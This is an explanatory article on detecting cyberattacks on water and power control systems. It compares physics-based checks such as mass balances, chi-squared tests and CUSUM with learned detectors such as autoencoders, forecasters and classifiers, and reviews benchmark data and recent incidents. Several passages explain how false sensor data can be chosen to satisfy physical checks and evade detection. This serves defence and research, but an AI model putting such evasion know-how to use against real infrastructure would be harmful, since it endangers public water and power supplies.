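# Combining physical models and machine learning to detect intrusions in critical infrastructure

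## How plants are controlled, attacked and monitored

An industrial control system consists of the sensors, controllers, actuators and supervisory computers that run a physical process, such as purifying water or distributing electricity. Utilities once kept these systems on private networks, but many have since connected them to public networks to save money and gain flexibility. Müller, Ziras and Heussen (2022) point out in *Assessment of Cyber-Physical Intrusion Detection and Classification for Industrial Control Systems* that this has exposed the systems to new kinds of attack. An intruder in a control system can cause physical damage, for example by flooding a pumping station.

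Intrusion detection for such plants means spotting an attack in the plant's data early enough for someone to act. Engineers have two main ways of doing this. A physics-based check tests whether readings and commands agree with a physical model of the plant. A learned detector uses machine learning to learn from past data what normal or hostile behaviour looks like. Some research groups combine the two in the hope that each will catch what the other misses. How well this works depends on details that are easiest to see in a single tank.

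### One tank and its controls

Suppose a tank with vertical walls and a floor of 10 square metres supplies a small town (the figures are invented). A pump adds 20 cubic metres of water an hour when it runs, and the town draws a steady 10. The level therefore rises one metre an hour with the pump on and falls one metre an hour with it off. A sensor measures the level, and flow meters on the inlet and outlet pipes measure the water entering and leaving.

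A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, receives the level reading about every second and runs a short program called the control logic. The controller starts the pump when the level falls to 2 metres and stops it when the level reaches 4 metres. The rim is at 5 metres. On an ordinary day, the level repeatedly rises for two hours and falls for two hours, tracing a sawtooth. The pump is an actuator, a device that acts on the process, as are valves and circuit breakers.

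The SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) layer sits above the controller. It collects readings from the plant, stores them and shows them on a screen, where an operator can start the pump by hand or change the 4-metre stopping point. The controller can keep running without the screen because it has its own program and connection to the sensor. Real systems are arranged the same way but have more components. The water testbed in the study by Müller and colleagues has eight tanks, 22 valves, six pumps, four controllers and one SCADA workstation.

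The controller and the operator have no direct contact with the water. They rely on readings sent over a wire or a radio link, and an intruder can exploit this reliance.

### Where an intruder can interfere

An attacker's most direct target is a sensor reading. If the level signal sticks at 3 metres while the pump is running, the controller works as programmed but never receives the value at which it should stop the pump, and the tank overflows two hours later. Researchers use the term false data injection for any attack that alters the measurements a control centre receives. They study it mostly in power grids, where operators work out the condition of the whole network from thousands of measurements.

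An intruder can also interfere with commands. When the level reaches 4 metres, the controller orders the pump to stop, but the intruder can block that order or follow it with a false order to start. The reading is accurate in this case, so an operator who looks at the screen will see 4.3 metres, above the 4-metre limit. To prevent this, the intruder may also falsify the displayed level. Falsifying readings to hide the effect of an attack is called concealment.

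An intruder can also change the control logic itself. If they set the pump's stopping point to 6 metres, which is above the tank's rim, the pump overfills the tank even though every reading is true and every command follows the program. A monitor that only compares the pump's behaviour with the controller's commands will find nothing wrong. The intruder can delete the high-level alarm as well.

Physics limits what an intruder can hide. When the level reading is stuck, the inlet meter still records 20 cubic metres an hour and the outlet meter 10, and a tank that gains 10 cubic metres an hour can't have a constant level. Physics-based checks rely on such contradictions. To avoid this one, the intruder would have to falsify the flow readings too and keep all three signals consistent.

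### The attacks of July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, a coordinated attack struck the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to a state agency's statement in Security Affairs' *Hackers Strike Minnesota Water Utilities, One Plant Briefly Offline*. Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, was hit hardest. An operator there found that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working, McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in about 90 minutes. In the meantime, the town used water from its water tower, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In Maple Plain, the attack affected some automated controls, but the City of Maple Plain (2026) said its staff kept water and sewage services running without interruption.

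The attacks extended beyond Minnesota. On 30 July, the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a warning, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), which reports attacks on utilities in at least seven states. Intruders reached controllers exposed to the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords, so utilities could no longer monitor their equipment and in some cases could not control it. The effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), also reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The FBI and EPA did not say who was responsible. By August, at least a dozen states had reported attacks and officials suspected a link to Iran-backed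 hackers, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*.

Most of these incidents are a poor test of sophisticated detectors, because operators don't need machine learning to discover that they are locked out of their own controllers. But one organisation in the FBI and EPA warning had a less visible problem, and discovered altered control programs only after noticing discrepancies in the logic at several sites.

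An earlier campaign was closer to the attacks that detection researchers worry about. The joint advisory by the FBI, CISA and other agencies, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), last updated on 22 July, describes intruders who manipulated the data on operators' screens and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so that equipment could enter unsafe conditions without warning. At one victim, the malicious program kept the logic the plant needed to run and overrode only the instructions that held it within safe limits. In the tank example, the pump would still start at 2 metres, but it would not stop at its set level and the alarm would not sound.

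Geller's *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (4 December 2026) describes a new campaign against water and energy control systems in the United States and Britain. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that the group behind the campaign had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers that serve safety functions.

### What a detector watches

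Most intrusion detectors watch network traffic. They record which devices exchange messages, how often, in what protocol and of what size, and raise an alarm at an unknown address or a burst of messages. A process-level detector uses the data inside the messages, such as tank levels, flows, pressures and the states of pumps and valves. If an intruder takes over an engineer's laptop and sends a well-formed command at an ordinary hour, the traffic may look routine even though the command will make a tank overflow. The level and flow readings may reveal the problem before the overflow happens.

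Conversely, a process-level detector cannot detect an intruder who is only exploring the network and has not yet affected the water. Müller and colleagues tested what each kind of data contributes. Their testbed produced one process record and an average of 2,633 network records per second during 20 cyberattacks and nine physical faults. The attacks ranged from scanning the network to intercepting messages between devices. Adding process data to network data improved detection for every type of attack. Berge and Li (2024), in *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning*, also found that combining the two improved detection on data from a real treatment plant, though they call their results preliminary.

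It may be impossible to tell a fault from an attack using process data alone, because leaks, worn pumps and drifting sensors also disturb the readings. Operators usually want to know about both, but they will soon ignore a detector that reports every fault as an attack.

The literature uses the word "hybrid" for at least three kinds of combination. Some papers use it for a system that pairs signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks, with anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal behaviour. Others, including Berge and Li, use it for the combination of network data with process data. From here on, a hybrid detector is one that uses both a physics-based check and a learned detector, whatever data they run on. A neural network that takes in packet counts and tank levels together is therefore not a hybrid unless something in the system also tests those levels against a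 model of the tank.

### How to score a detector

Most detectors compute a score, typically one for each minute of operation. The score might be the residual, which is the difference between the level a sensor reports and the level a model predicts. An alarm goes off when the score passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms, which are alarms during normal operation. Noise or a pump starting can trigger them.

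The invented counts below show one detector at two thresholds over 10,000 minutes (about a week), including 200 minutes when the plant was under attack.

| Threshold | Attack minutes, alarm | Attack minutes, no alarm | Normal minutes, alarm | Normal minutes, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 50 | 100 | 9,700 |
| Low | 180 | 20 | 720 | 9,080 |

Recall, another name for the detection rate, is the share of attack that raises an alarm: 150 of 200 minutes at the high threshold, or 75%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 150 of 250, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of normal operation that raises an alarm, 100 of 9,800 minutes, about 1%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

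$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a detector can't get a good F1 by sounding the alarm all day. With the low threshold, recall rises to 90%, but precision falls to 20% and F1 to 0.33. Operators would face twelve hours of false alarms a week to detect another half hour of attacks.

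Because a detector's results depend on its threshold, researchers often report a measure that covers all thresholds. They plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies and take the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen minute of attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen minute of normal operation. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5.

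A detector can have a high AUC and still raise mostly false alarms. Drawing the curve as straight lines through the two thresholds in the table gives an area of about 0.94, yet four in five alarms at the lower threshold are false. Normal minutes outnumber attack minutes by 49 to 1, so a false alarm rate that looks tiny on the plot still produces far more false alarms than true ones.

Recall measured in minutes also doesn't show how many attacks a detector caught. Suppose the 200 minutes of attack were four attacks of 50 minutes each. A detector that caught three from start to finish and missed the fourth would score 150 minutes. A detector that noticed all four but lost track of each before the end could get the same score, and most plant managers would much prefer it. Several measures are meant to correct this, including eTaF1, a version of F1 that accounts for how long attacks and alarms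 last.

### The standard test data

Utilities seldom publish recordings of attacks on themselves, so research on detection leans heavily on a few public data sets and models.

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small but real treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, which has used it since 2015 to stage attacks and record the results. Berge and Li describe a plant of about 90 square metres that takes water through six stages, from raw intake to reverse osmosis and filter cleaning. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that it treats five gallons a minute and has 51 sensors and actuators. Papers disagree on whether the main recording contains 35 or 36 attacks, and this paper gives both numbers. One attack shifts a detection rate by under three percentage points, so the discrepancy matters when comparing detectors whose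 rates are that close.

WADI (Water Distribution) is also a small physical testbed, a distribution network with booster pumps, raised reservoirs and consumers. Nijsse and colleagues count 127 channels of sensor and actuator data, well over twice as many as in SWaT.

BATADAL simulates C-Town, a medium-sized city network with seven tanks and 11 pumps. It began as a competition in which seven teams presented their detectors in 2017. WaterFutures' *BATADAL (BATtle of the Attack Detection ALgorithms)* lists 43 readings for each point in time. The data cover a year of normal operation, about six months with several attacks (only some of them labeled), and a three-month test set with several more. The simulated intruder may have falsified some of the readings, so the data also test detectors against concealment.

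The usual test case for electricity is the IEEE 118-bus grid, a computer model of a transmission network with 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. The model includes no attacks, so each research group simulates its own measurements and falsifies some of them. The number and difficulty of the attacks therefore vary between papers, and two detection rates reported for this grid may come from quite different tests.

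Recorded attacks are few, and each one spans many consecutive readings. If a researcher shuffles the readings before dividing them into training and test data, parts of the same attack end up in both sets, and the detector is tested on attacks it was partly trained on. Müller and colleagues found this flaw in several earlier studies and avoided it by keeping each attack whole and reserving the last two of each type for testing.

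## The case for checking data against physics

Some control engineers favour physics-based checks because an intruder can change what a sensor reports but not how water or electricity behaves. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, point out that a monitor can use this to check commands as well as readings. If the controller orders an intake valve to open and the reported water level doesn't rise, something is wrong with the controller, the valve or the sensor.

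Checking data against physics requires no examples of attacks, because water obeys the conservation of mass whatever malicious software an intruder writes. This is useful because few attacks have been recorded. A physics-based alarm also shows which physical relation the data violated. If the inflow, outflow and level readings for one tank no longer agree, the operator has three instruments to inspect instead of a whole plant.

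Engineers have compared sensor readings with models for more than forty years to find worn or broken equipment, and physics-based attack detection grew out of that work. But equipment fails at random, whereas an intruder may choose false values to pass the check. Most of the difficulties with physics-based detection come from this difference.

### A mass balance

Take the invented tank again, with its floor of 10 square metres, and suppose that 36 cubic metres an hour now flow in and 18 flow out. The tank gains 18 cubic metres an hour, or 3 in ten minutes, so the level should rise by

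$$\Delta h = \frac{(36-18)\ \text{m}^3/\text{h} \times \tfrac{1}{6}\ \text{h}}{10\ \text{m}^2} = 0.30\ \text{m}.$$

The level sensor reports a rise of only 0.05 metres, which leaves a residual of 0.25 metres. If instrument noise normally makes the reported and calculated rises differ by about 0.02 metres (one standard deviation), the residual is 12.5 standard deviations, far more than noise could plausibly produce.

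The residual alone can't separate an attack from a fault, since a leak of 15 cubic metres an hour would produce the same figure.

Engineers can write such a model down from physical equations, as here, or estimate one from recordings of the plant, which they call system identification. Some detectors predict a tank's next level only from its earlier levels. Such a model can reproduce the daily sawtooth, but it doesn't account for whether the pump is running. Urbina and colleagues found that models that include the plant's inputs, such as flows and pump commands, work better than models of the sensor readings alone. Where the inputs are missing, a model that links several sensors still works better than a separate model for each sensor.

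### State estimation and the chi-squared test

A power grid has far more relations than a tank, and its operators need quantities that no meter measures directly. They therefore rely on state estimation, which finds the condition of the grid that best explains all the measurements together. Ruben, Dhulipala and colleagues, in *Hybrid data-driven physics model-based framework for enhanced cyber-physical smart grid security*, set out the standard method and apply it to 712 measurements on the IEEE 118-bus grid. It starts from the equation

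$$z = h(x) + e.$$

Here *z* is the list of measurements and *x* is the unknown state. The function *h* comes from the physics of the network and gives the measurements that a state would produce if the meters were perfect, and *e* is the measurement error. Weighted least squares then picks the state that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$J(x) = \sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

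Each squared residual counts in proportion to the meter's precision, because σ is the standard deviation of that meter's error.

A pipe junction shows the method at its smallest. One pipe brings water in and two take it out. The meters read 100 in, and 60 and 30 out, each with a standard deviation of 2. The unknown state consists of the two outflows, since the inflow must equal their sum. No pair of outflows fits all three readings, because 10 units are missing. Least squares spreads the discrepancy evenly and settles on 96.7 in, and 63.3 and 33.3 out. Each meter is now off by 3.33, or 1.67 standard deviations, and the three squares add up to

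$$J = 3 \times \left(\frac{3.33}{2}\right)^2 \approx 8.33.$$

The chi-squared test compares this figure with what noise alone would produce. If the errors are normally distributed, *J* follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns, here three minus two. With one degree of freedom, noise alone would push *J* above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The junction's 8.33 is well above that, so the test raises an alarm.

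The 5% threshold is common in the literature, and Ruben and colleagues use it, but at a junction tested once a minute it would raise 72 false alarms a day, which few control rooms could tolerate. Reducing that to one a day would require raising the threshold to about 11.5, and the missing 10 units would then not trigger an alarm.

### One instant or a run of readings

Noise pushes the readings one way in one minute and the other way in the next, while a falsified meter may stay wrong for hours. A test that adds up residuals over time can use that difference. The best-known one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total *S* that starts at zero and changes with every new residual *r*:

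$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\ S_k + |r_k| - \delta).$$

The allowance δ is a little larger than the typical residual in normal operation, so the total keeps falling back to zero. An alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold.

At the junction, noise alone causes an average imbalance of about 2.8. If the detector subtracts an allowance of 5 from each minute's imbalance and raises an alarm when the running total exceeds 20, noise would almost never trigger an alarm. A steady imbalance of 10 adds 5 to the total each minute and triggers an alarm in the fifth minute, but the attack continues in the meantime.

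Urbina and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on SWaT. In one trial, the acid-dosing pump kept running after a command to stop, while its status signal showed that it had stopped. Only the accumulating test, CUSUM, raised an alarm. In another series of trials, they used a mass balance like the one above to protect a tank that overflows 0.3 metres above the level at which the controller closes the inlet. They ran 20 attacks, averaging 40 minutes, that stayed below the alarm threshold. With the single-instant test, such attacks could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. With CUSUM, at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes, the hidden deviation stayed too small to cause a spill.

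That is still eight or nine false alarms a day from one tank, and the estimate is based on eight hours of normal operation. It is more certain that CUSUM is the better test than that the exact figures are right, because CUSUM also did better on data from a large working US water utility, into which the researchers had inserted attacks. Yet the vast majority of the roughly 45 papers in their 2016 survey tested one instant at a time. Urbina and colleagues suspect that control theorists prefer such tests because theorems about them are easier to prove.

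These experiments also led the researchers to distrust detection rates. CUSUM would have caught 100% of the random attacks on SWaT, because they were so easy to detect, and none of the attacks designed to stay below its threshold. Neither rate describes the detector very well. They propose plotting the worst damage an undetected attacker can do against the average time between false alarms. By this measure, a good detector may miss an attack as long as the attack can do little damage.

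### Errors that fit the model

Accumulating residuals doesn't help when the residual is zero. Suppose the true flows at the junction are 90 in, and 60 and 30 out, and the inlet meter reads 10 too high. That error is five standard deviations, so its weighted square is 25, but the test statistic is only 8.33. Least squares absorbs the rest by moving all three estimates away from the true flows.

Any set of errors splits into two parts in this way. For the inlet, first outlet and second outlet, the split is

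$$(10,\ 0,\ 0) = (3.33,\ -3.33,\ -3.33) + (6.67,\ 3.33,\ 3.33).$$

The first part breaks the balance and appears in the residuals. The second part satisfies the balance, since 6.67 in equals 3.33 plus 3.33 out, so it does not appear in the residuals. Ruben and colleagues call these the detectable and undetectable components of the error. At this junction, the undetectable component accounts for two thirds of the error's weighted square.

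A single faulty meter always leaves some imbalance here, but falsified readings can be chosen to leave none. If the inlet meter and one outlet meter both read 10 too high, the flows balance and *J* is zero, although two of the three readings are false. A physics-based check can reject only data that no real state of the plant would produce, so it misses false readings that match a different real state. Ruben and colleagues call the result of such an attack a "physically possible but wrong solution". They try to allow for the undetectable component by scaling up each residual according to how much of an error at that meter the model would absorb. This makes the test more sensitive to partly hidden errors, but it doesn't help when the residuals are zero.

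Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that false data of this kind can pass the standard tests in power grids, and others later confirmed this on software that the energy sector uses. An intruder generally has to alter several measurements consistently, which takes access and knowledge of the network. The defender can make this harder by adding meters. A second meter on the junction's inlet would raise the detectable share of the same inlet error from one third to three fifths, and an intruder who wanted to leave no trace would have to falsify that meter too. Some researchers have worked out which few sensors a grid operator should protect first.

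Noise also makes an attack easier to hide. In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) simulated a chemical reactor whose reported liquid level drifted slowly away from the true one. The reactor overflowed 34 hours after the attack began, and a chi-squared test raised no alarm before the level passed the safety limit. They therefore use the physical model to calculate whether a hidden attack could push the plant from its current condition into an unsafe one, and how close to unsafe it may already be. If the danger is high enough, operators get an early warning and can start to collect evidence or take precautions. In simulation, the warnings came well before the damage. A warning does not show that an attack is under way, because a plant can be vulnerable with no intruder present. The system also takes considerable human effort to set up.

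Another response is to disturb the plant on purpose. The control centre makes small, unpredictable changes, such as altering a pump's speed, and checks that the sensor readings change as the physics requires. If an intruder is replaying old readings, they won't show the expected response. An intruder who knows the plant well and can see the commands may still be able to fake it. Plant managers are also reluctant to run equipment away from its best setting just to test the sensors.

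Where the detector gets its data also matters. Many plants would find it easiest to connect one to the supervisory network, but there it receives only what the controllers pass on. The malicious software Stuxnet took over a controller and made it send centrifuges harmful speed commands while sending normal-looking reports to the control centre. A detector on the wiring between the controller and its sensors and actuators can catch such an attack. According to Urbina and colleagues, if any two of the sensor, controller and actuator are trustworthy, an attack on the third is detectable in principle. If only the controller or only the actuator is trustworthy, an attack may go completely unnoticed.

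### Mining the relations from normal data

Critics of physics-based detection more often complain about the work it requires. Somebody has to write the equations for every tank, pump and filter, and keep them accurate enough to avoid false alarms. A group of experts from Singapore's public utility spent months trying to model SWaT and failed. A small town's waterworks has no such experts, so its engineers might model only the main flows and leave the rest of the plant unchecked.

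Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues reply in *GeCos Replacing Experts* (USENIX Security 2025) that a computer can find the relations in recordings of normal operation. Wolsing explains in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (2026) that the project grew out of a set of very simple detectors he and his colleagues had built, such as one that checks whether each reading stays within its usual range. These worked surprisingly well, but they checked only one value at a time, so an intruder who altered several values together might escape them. The new detector, GeCo, checks values against one another.

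GeCo builds one equation for each sensor and actuator. The equation predicts the next value from the present one plus the influence of up to three other values, either added together or multiplied. The program doesn't need to know which instruments belong together. It tries every combination, fits the coefficients by least squares and keeps the equation with the smallest average squared error. For SWaT this means about 1.8 million fits. For the level of the first tank, the search arrived at

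$$\text{level}_t = 1.0 \times \text{level}_{t-1} + 0.192 \times \text{inflow} - 0.197 \times \text{outflow} + 0.009.$$

The program recovered the tank's mass balance by selecting the right two flow meters from dozens of signals and giving them nearly equal and opposite weights. If the level is in millimetres, the flows are in cubic metres an hour and readings arrive every second, the weights imply a tank floor area of about 1.4 square metres.

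In operation, GeCo runs a separate CUSUM test on the residuals of each equation. The allowance is the average residual in the training data plus one standard deviation. The alarm threshold is the highest CUSUM total in training, multiplied by a safety factor. Engineers can also add templates for particular kinds of physics. With a template for mixing warm and cold water, GeCo found the right instruments for a heated tank in HAI, a public data set from a test rig that combines real equipment with simulation.

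Wolsing and colleagues tested GeCo on HAI and the three standard water data sets. They counted an alarm as false only if it was at least a minute away from any attack.

| Data set | Attacks detected | False alarms | F1 | eTaF1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 31 of 36 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 15.1 hours |
| WADI | 11 of 14 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 46.9 days |
| HAI | 45 of 50 | 8 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 1.3 days |
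| BATADAL | 14 of 14 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 3.6 minutes |

(Their text mentions six missed attacks on SWaT, but their detection rate of 86.1% leaves five.) GeCo came first on 23 of 32 measures when compared with five other detectors. The difference was clearest in false alarms. Invariant, a rival that mines logical rules from data, also found 86.1% of the SWaT attacks and all of the BATADAL attacks, but it raised 182 false alarms on SWaT and 865 on BATADAL.

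The comparison isn't entirely even. Wolsing and colleagues ran reconstructed versions of the rival detectors, and some did worse than in their original publications. Invariant's developers had reported that it found every attack in WADI, but the reconstruction found 43%. GeCo's own safety factor also differed between data sets, from 1.3 for WADI to 8.0 for HAI, and a plant with no recorded attacks could tune that factor only by false alarms. On BATADAL, however, GeCo performed well over a wide range of settings. With its default settings, it also found all five attacks on a simulated chemical plant, including three meant to be subtle, with no false alarms.

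Hand-written rules did less well on SWaT. The researchers gathered 63 from earlier publications, discarded 14 duplicates and dropped another 16 because they raised too many false alarms. The remaining 33 detected just over half of the attacks and raised three false alarms. So expert knowledge was incomplete even for a plant that many research groups had studied for years, and part of it didn't match the recorded data.

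### Whether engineers understand the alarms

A mined relation is useful to an operator only if it still helps locate the problem. GeCo's alarms did so in most cases. In a graph that links each value to the other values in its equation, the alarms were on average half a link away from the component under attack.

Wolsing and colleagues also interviewed six engineers and security specialists from the energy, manufacturing, automotive and IT security industries. Each looked at GeCo's alarms for three attacks on SWaT's first tank and for one false alarm, and explained what had happened and what they would do. They identified the origin of the attack in 17 of 18 cases and suggested sensible next steps for every attack, such as checking the real water level or switching a pump to see whether the reading changed. Only three recognised the false alarm, though two others said they could find no attack.

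This evidence is encouraging but slight. The researchers recruited the six participants through their own professional and personal contacts, chose a part of the plant that is easy to understand, and didn't ask anyone to diagnose the same attacks with a different detector. The interviews show that engineers can read these alarms, but not how much the equations helped, since a plain chart of the tank's readings might have been enough to diagnose some of the attacks.

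### What a mined relation can guarantee

GeCo's main practical weakness is how long its search takes. The time grows steeply with the number of values, and for the 122 values in WADI the search took almost 47 days on a computer running 128 threads at once. Engineers could shorten it by listing which parts of the plant are connected, though Wolsing warns that this might exclude relations nobody had thought of. Using only a tenth of the BATADAL recording also cut training time by 84% and hardly changed F1.

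The recording must also consist mostly of normal operation. Leaving two attacks in the training data lowered F1 by four percentage points on average and by nine on HAI. This loss is modest, but attacks in the training data would not affect a check that an engineer derives from the conservation of mass.

Part of the original argument for physics therefore doesn't apply to GeCo. An engineer knows why a mass balance holds and can expect it to hold next year, whereas a mined equation is only known to have held during the recording. If two pumps happened to run together throughout, the program might link them, and an ordinary change of schedule would then raise an alarm. GeCo addresses this by producing equations short enough to read. An engineer who knows the plant can recognise the tank balance, and can question the link between the pumps and correct it. Reading 122 short equations is also much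 less work than deriving them.

Mining the equations doesn't remove the older limit either, because false data that satisfied all of them would leave no residual, just as at the junction. Wolsing and colleagues argue that an intruder would have to falsify nearly every value consistently to stay hidden, since GeCo's equations link most of the plant together. They tested this only on recorded attacks, whose designers had never seen GeCo.

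## The case for learning what normal looks like

GeCo finds only the kinds of relation its designers allowed for. Supporters of learned detectors want to remove that restriction. A neural network trained on a plant's recordings can also pick up regularities that nobody specified in advance, such as the town's morning peak in demand or the night shift's habit of flushing a filter before going home.

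Learning what normal looks like could help catch false data that a physics-based check has to accept, such as the two matching false readings at the pipe junction. A detector trained on a recording of normal operation can still raise an alarm if the junction has never carried that much water at four in the morning, because the readings are unusual even though they are physically possible.

### What the manual leaves out

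Junejo and Yau (2016), in *Data Driven Physical Modelling For Intrusion Detection In Cyber Physical Systems*, argue that hand-built models are costly, sensitive to noise and incomplete. Their example is the first stage of SWaT, where water enters a tank through a motorised valve. The valve takes up to a dozen seconds to open, although the manual says it opens at once, and the flow then needs about as long to reach its normal rate. The flow can exceed the manual's figure by 11%, and the meter sometimes registers flow when the valve is closed. An engineer who works from the manual has to treat all these differences as noise and set a looser threshold to allow for them.

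Recordings can also justify a tighter limit. The controller's program gives 1,100 litres as the tank's upper limit, but in normal operation the level never passed 903 litres, because the intake valve closes at 900. A detector fitted to the recordings can therefore raise an alarm almost 200 litres earlier.

Plants change with age, as Umer and Jilani (2022) point out in *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, but a model written from the design documents doesn't change with them. A physical model fitted to recordings from the plant could capture a slow valve, as a learned model could, but it is less likely to capture the night shift's habits, because they don't follow from the physics of the plant.

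### Compress, rebuild and compare

According to Nijsse and colleagues, the standard learned detector on the water and power testbeds is the autoencoder, a neural network that needs no examples of attacks. Its encoder compresses the plant's readings into a few numbers, and its decoder estimates the original readings from those numbers. Training adjusts both parts until the estimates match recordings of normal operation as closely as possible. Because a few numbers can't store every reading separately, the network has to use the relations between readings.

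A minimal (invented) autoencoder has two inputs, a pump's speed and the flow behind it, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. In normal operation the two are nearly equal, so one number is enough to describe both. The encoder takes their average *c*, and the decoder returns *c* for each. The reconstruction error is

$$E = (x_1 - c)^2 + (x_2 - c)^2, \qquad c = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}.$$

With the pump at 0.80 and the flow at 0.78, *c* is 0.79 and the error is 0.0002. If an intruder makes the flow meter report 0.20 while the pump still runs at 0.80, the decoder returns 0.50 for both and the error rises to 0.18, 900 times larger. The detector uses this error as its score.

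This small network uses only a straight-line relation, so it is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that process engineers had adopted by the early 1990s (Blakely, 2026, *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*). Larger autoencoders can also learn curved relations. Many take in a short window of readings instead of a single instant, so they can learn how the plant's readings change over time as well as their usual values.

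### Predict the next reading

A forecaster uses time more directly, by predicting the next readings from the most recent ones and raising an alarm if the prediction and the new readings differ too much. Niu, Li and Sun (2018), in *Dynamic Detection of False Data Injection Attack in Smart Grid*, built one for a simulated 39-bus grid that sent ten measurements a second. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries forward a summary of earlier readings and learns what to keep in it and what to discard. They were concerned about an intruder who records a real event, such as a generator shutting down, and later feeds the recording to the control centre. Each instant of the recording looks plausible, so a test that examines one instant at a time is unlikely to detect it. The replayed event may look out of place given the readings before it, but Niu and colleagues doubted that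 measurements alone would always be enough, so they also gave the LSTM data on message traffic.

A forecaster can catch false readings that satisfy a mass balance, as the town's tank shows. Suppose the town draws 15 cubic metres an hour between six and eight in the morning instead of the usual 10. With the pump on, the level then rises by about 8 centimetres in ten minutes. An intruder who reports a draw of 10 and a matching rise of 17 centimetres satisfies the mass balance. A forecaster that takes the time of day into account predicts a rise of 8 and raises an alarm. It would also raise an alarm on a public holiday, when people get up late and use less water in those hours, because its prediction is based on the town's usual routine.

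### Learn from labelled attacks

A supervised classifier learns from recordings of both normal operation and attacks, in which someone has labeled each row as one or the other. The training program looks for a rule that reproduces the labels. A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups, while a random forest builds many decision trees and combines their votes. Once trained, the classifier applies its rule to each new row.

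Junejo and Yau trained nine classifiers on eight hours of data from SWaT's first stage, with the same ten types of attack in the training and test data. The best classified about 99.8% of the test records correctly and usually recognised an attack within its first second. These figures make the method look better than it is, because a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 93% of the time, and the researchers tuned each classifier on the same data they used for testing. Of the six best classifiers, three entirely missed one type of attack, in which the reported tank level drops faster than normal but stays within its usual range, and the other three flagged only 10% of it. A mass balance should catch this attack easily, since no flow of water would account for the drop.

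When researchers say that a good detector "generalises", they mean different things for different designs. An autoencoder or forecaster must handle normal days that were absent from its training data, or it will raise constant false alarms. It must also fail to reproduce attacks, so a network flexible enough to rebuild any readings would be useless. A supervised classifier generalises if it recognises kinds of attack that were not in its training data. Neither ability lets an operator move a detector to another plant without retraining it there.

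### Early results from power grids

Much of the early enthusiasm came from research on power grids, where false data can pass the residual test. Ozay, Esnaola and colleagues (2015), in *Machine Learning Methods for Attack Detection in the Smart Grid*, compared supervised classifiers with state estimation on simulated grids of 9, 57 and 118 buses. The simulated attacker picked measurements at random and added random values with the same mean and spread as the real measurements. The classifiers learned to label each measurement as secure or attacked, while state estimation used the chi-squared test at the 5% threshold.

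The researchers reasoned that an attack can leave no residual and still move the measurements away from their usual values. A classifier that compares measurements with past examples can use that distance to detect the attack. They also showed that this method fails when the altered measurements match normal ones. For example, if two meters should read 3 and 5 and an intruder subtracts 1 from each, they read 2 and 4. If two untampered meters also read 2 and 4, no classifier can separate the pairs by their values.

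Overall, the best classifiers beat state estimation on both observable attacks, which leave a residual, and unobservable ones, which don't. One of them, sparse logistic regression, classifies using a weighted sum with few nonzero weights. On the 57-bus grid, it kept accuracy and recall above 0.9 however many meters the attacker reached. State estimation gave more false alarms than the classifiers.

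This was good evidence that the residual test discards useful information, but the conditions favoured learning. The attacks in the training and test data were generated by the same random procedure, and the false values were as large as real readings. Ozay and colleagues assumed that normal operation didn't drift, and warned that classifiers may also fail when the false values are small compared with noise. The recall of state estimation on the 57-bus grid kept rising as the attacker reached more meters, which is hard to explain if the larger attacks left no residual.

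In *Real-Time Cyber-Physical False Data Attack Detection in Smart Grids Using Neural Networks*, Ferragut, Laska and colleagues (2017) simulated voltage and current readings on a 30-bus grid under a wide variety of loads. A neural network learned how the readings from different sensors depend on one another, and a classifier then used the network's outputs to detect and locate falsified data. The system detected replay attacks, in which an intruder substitutes old readings for current ones, with 99% accuracy.

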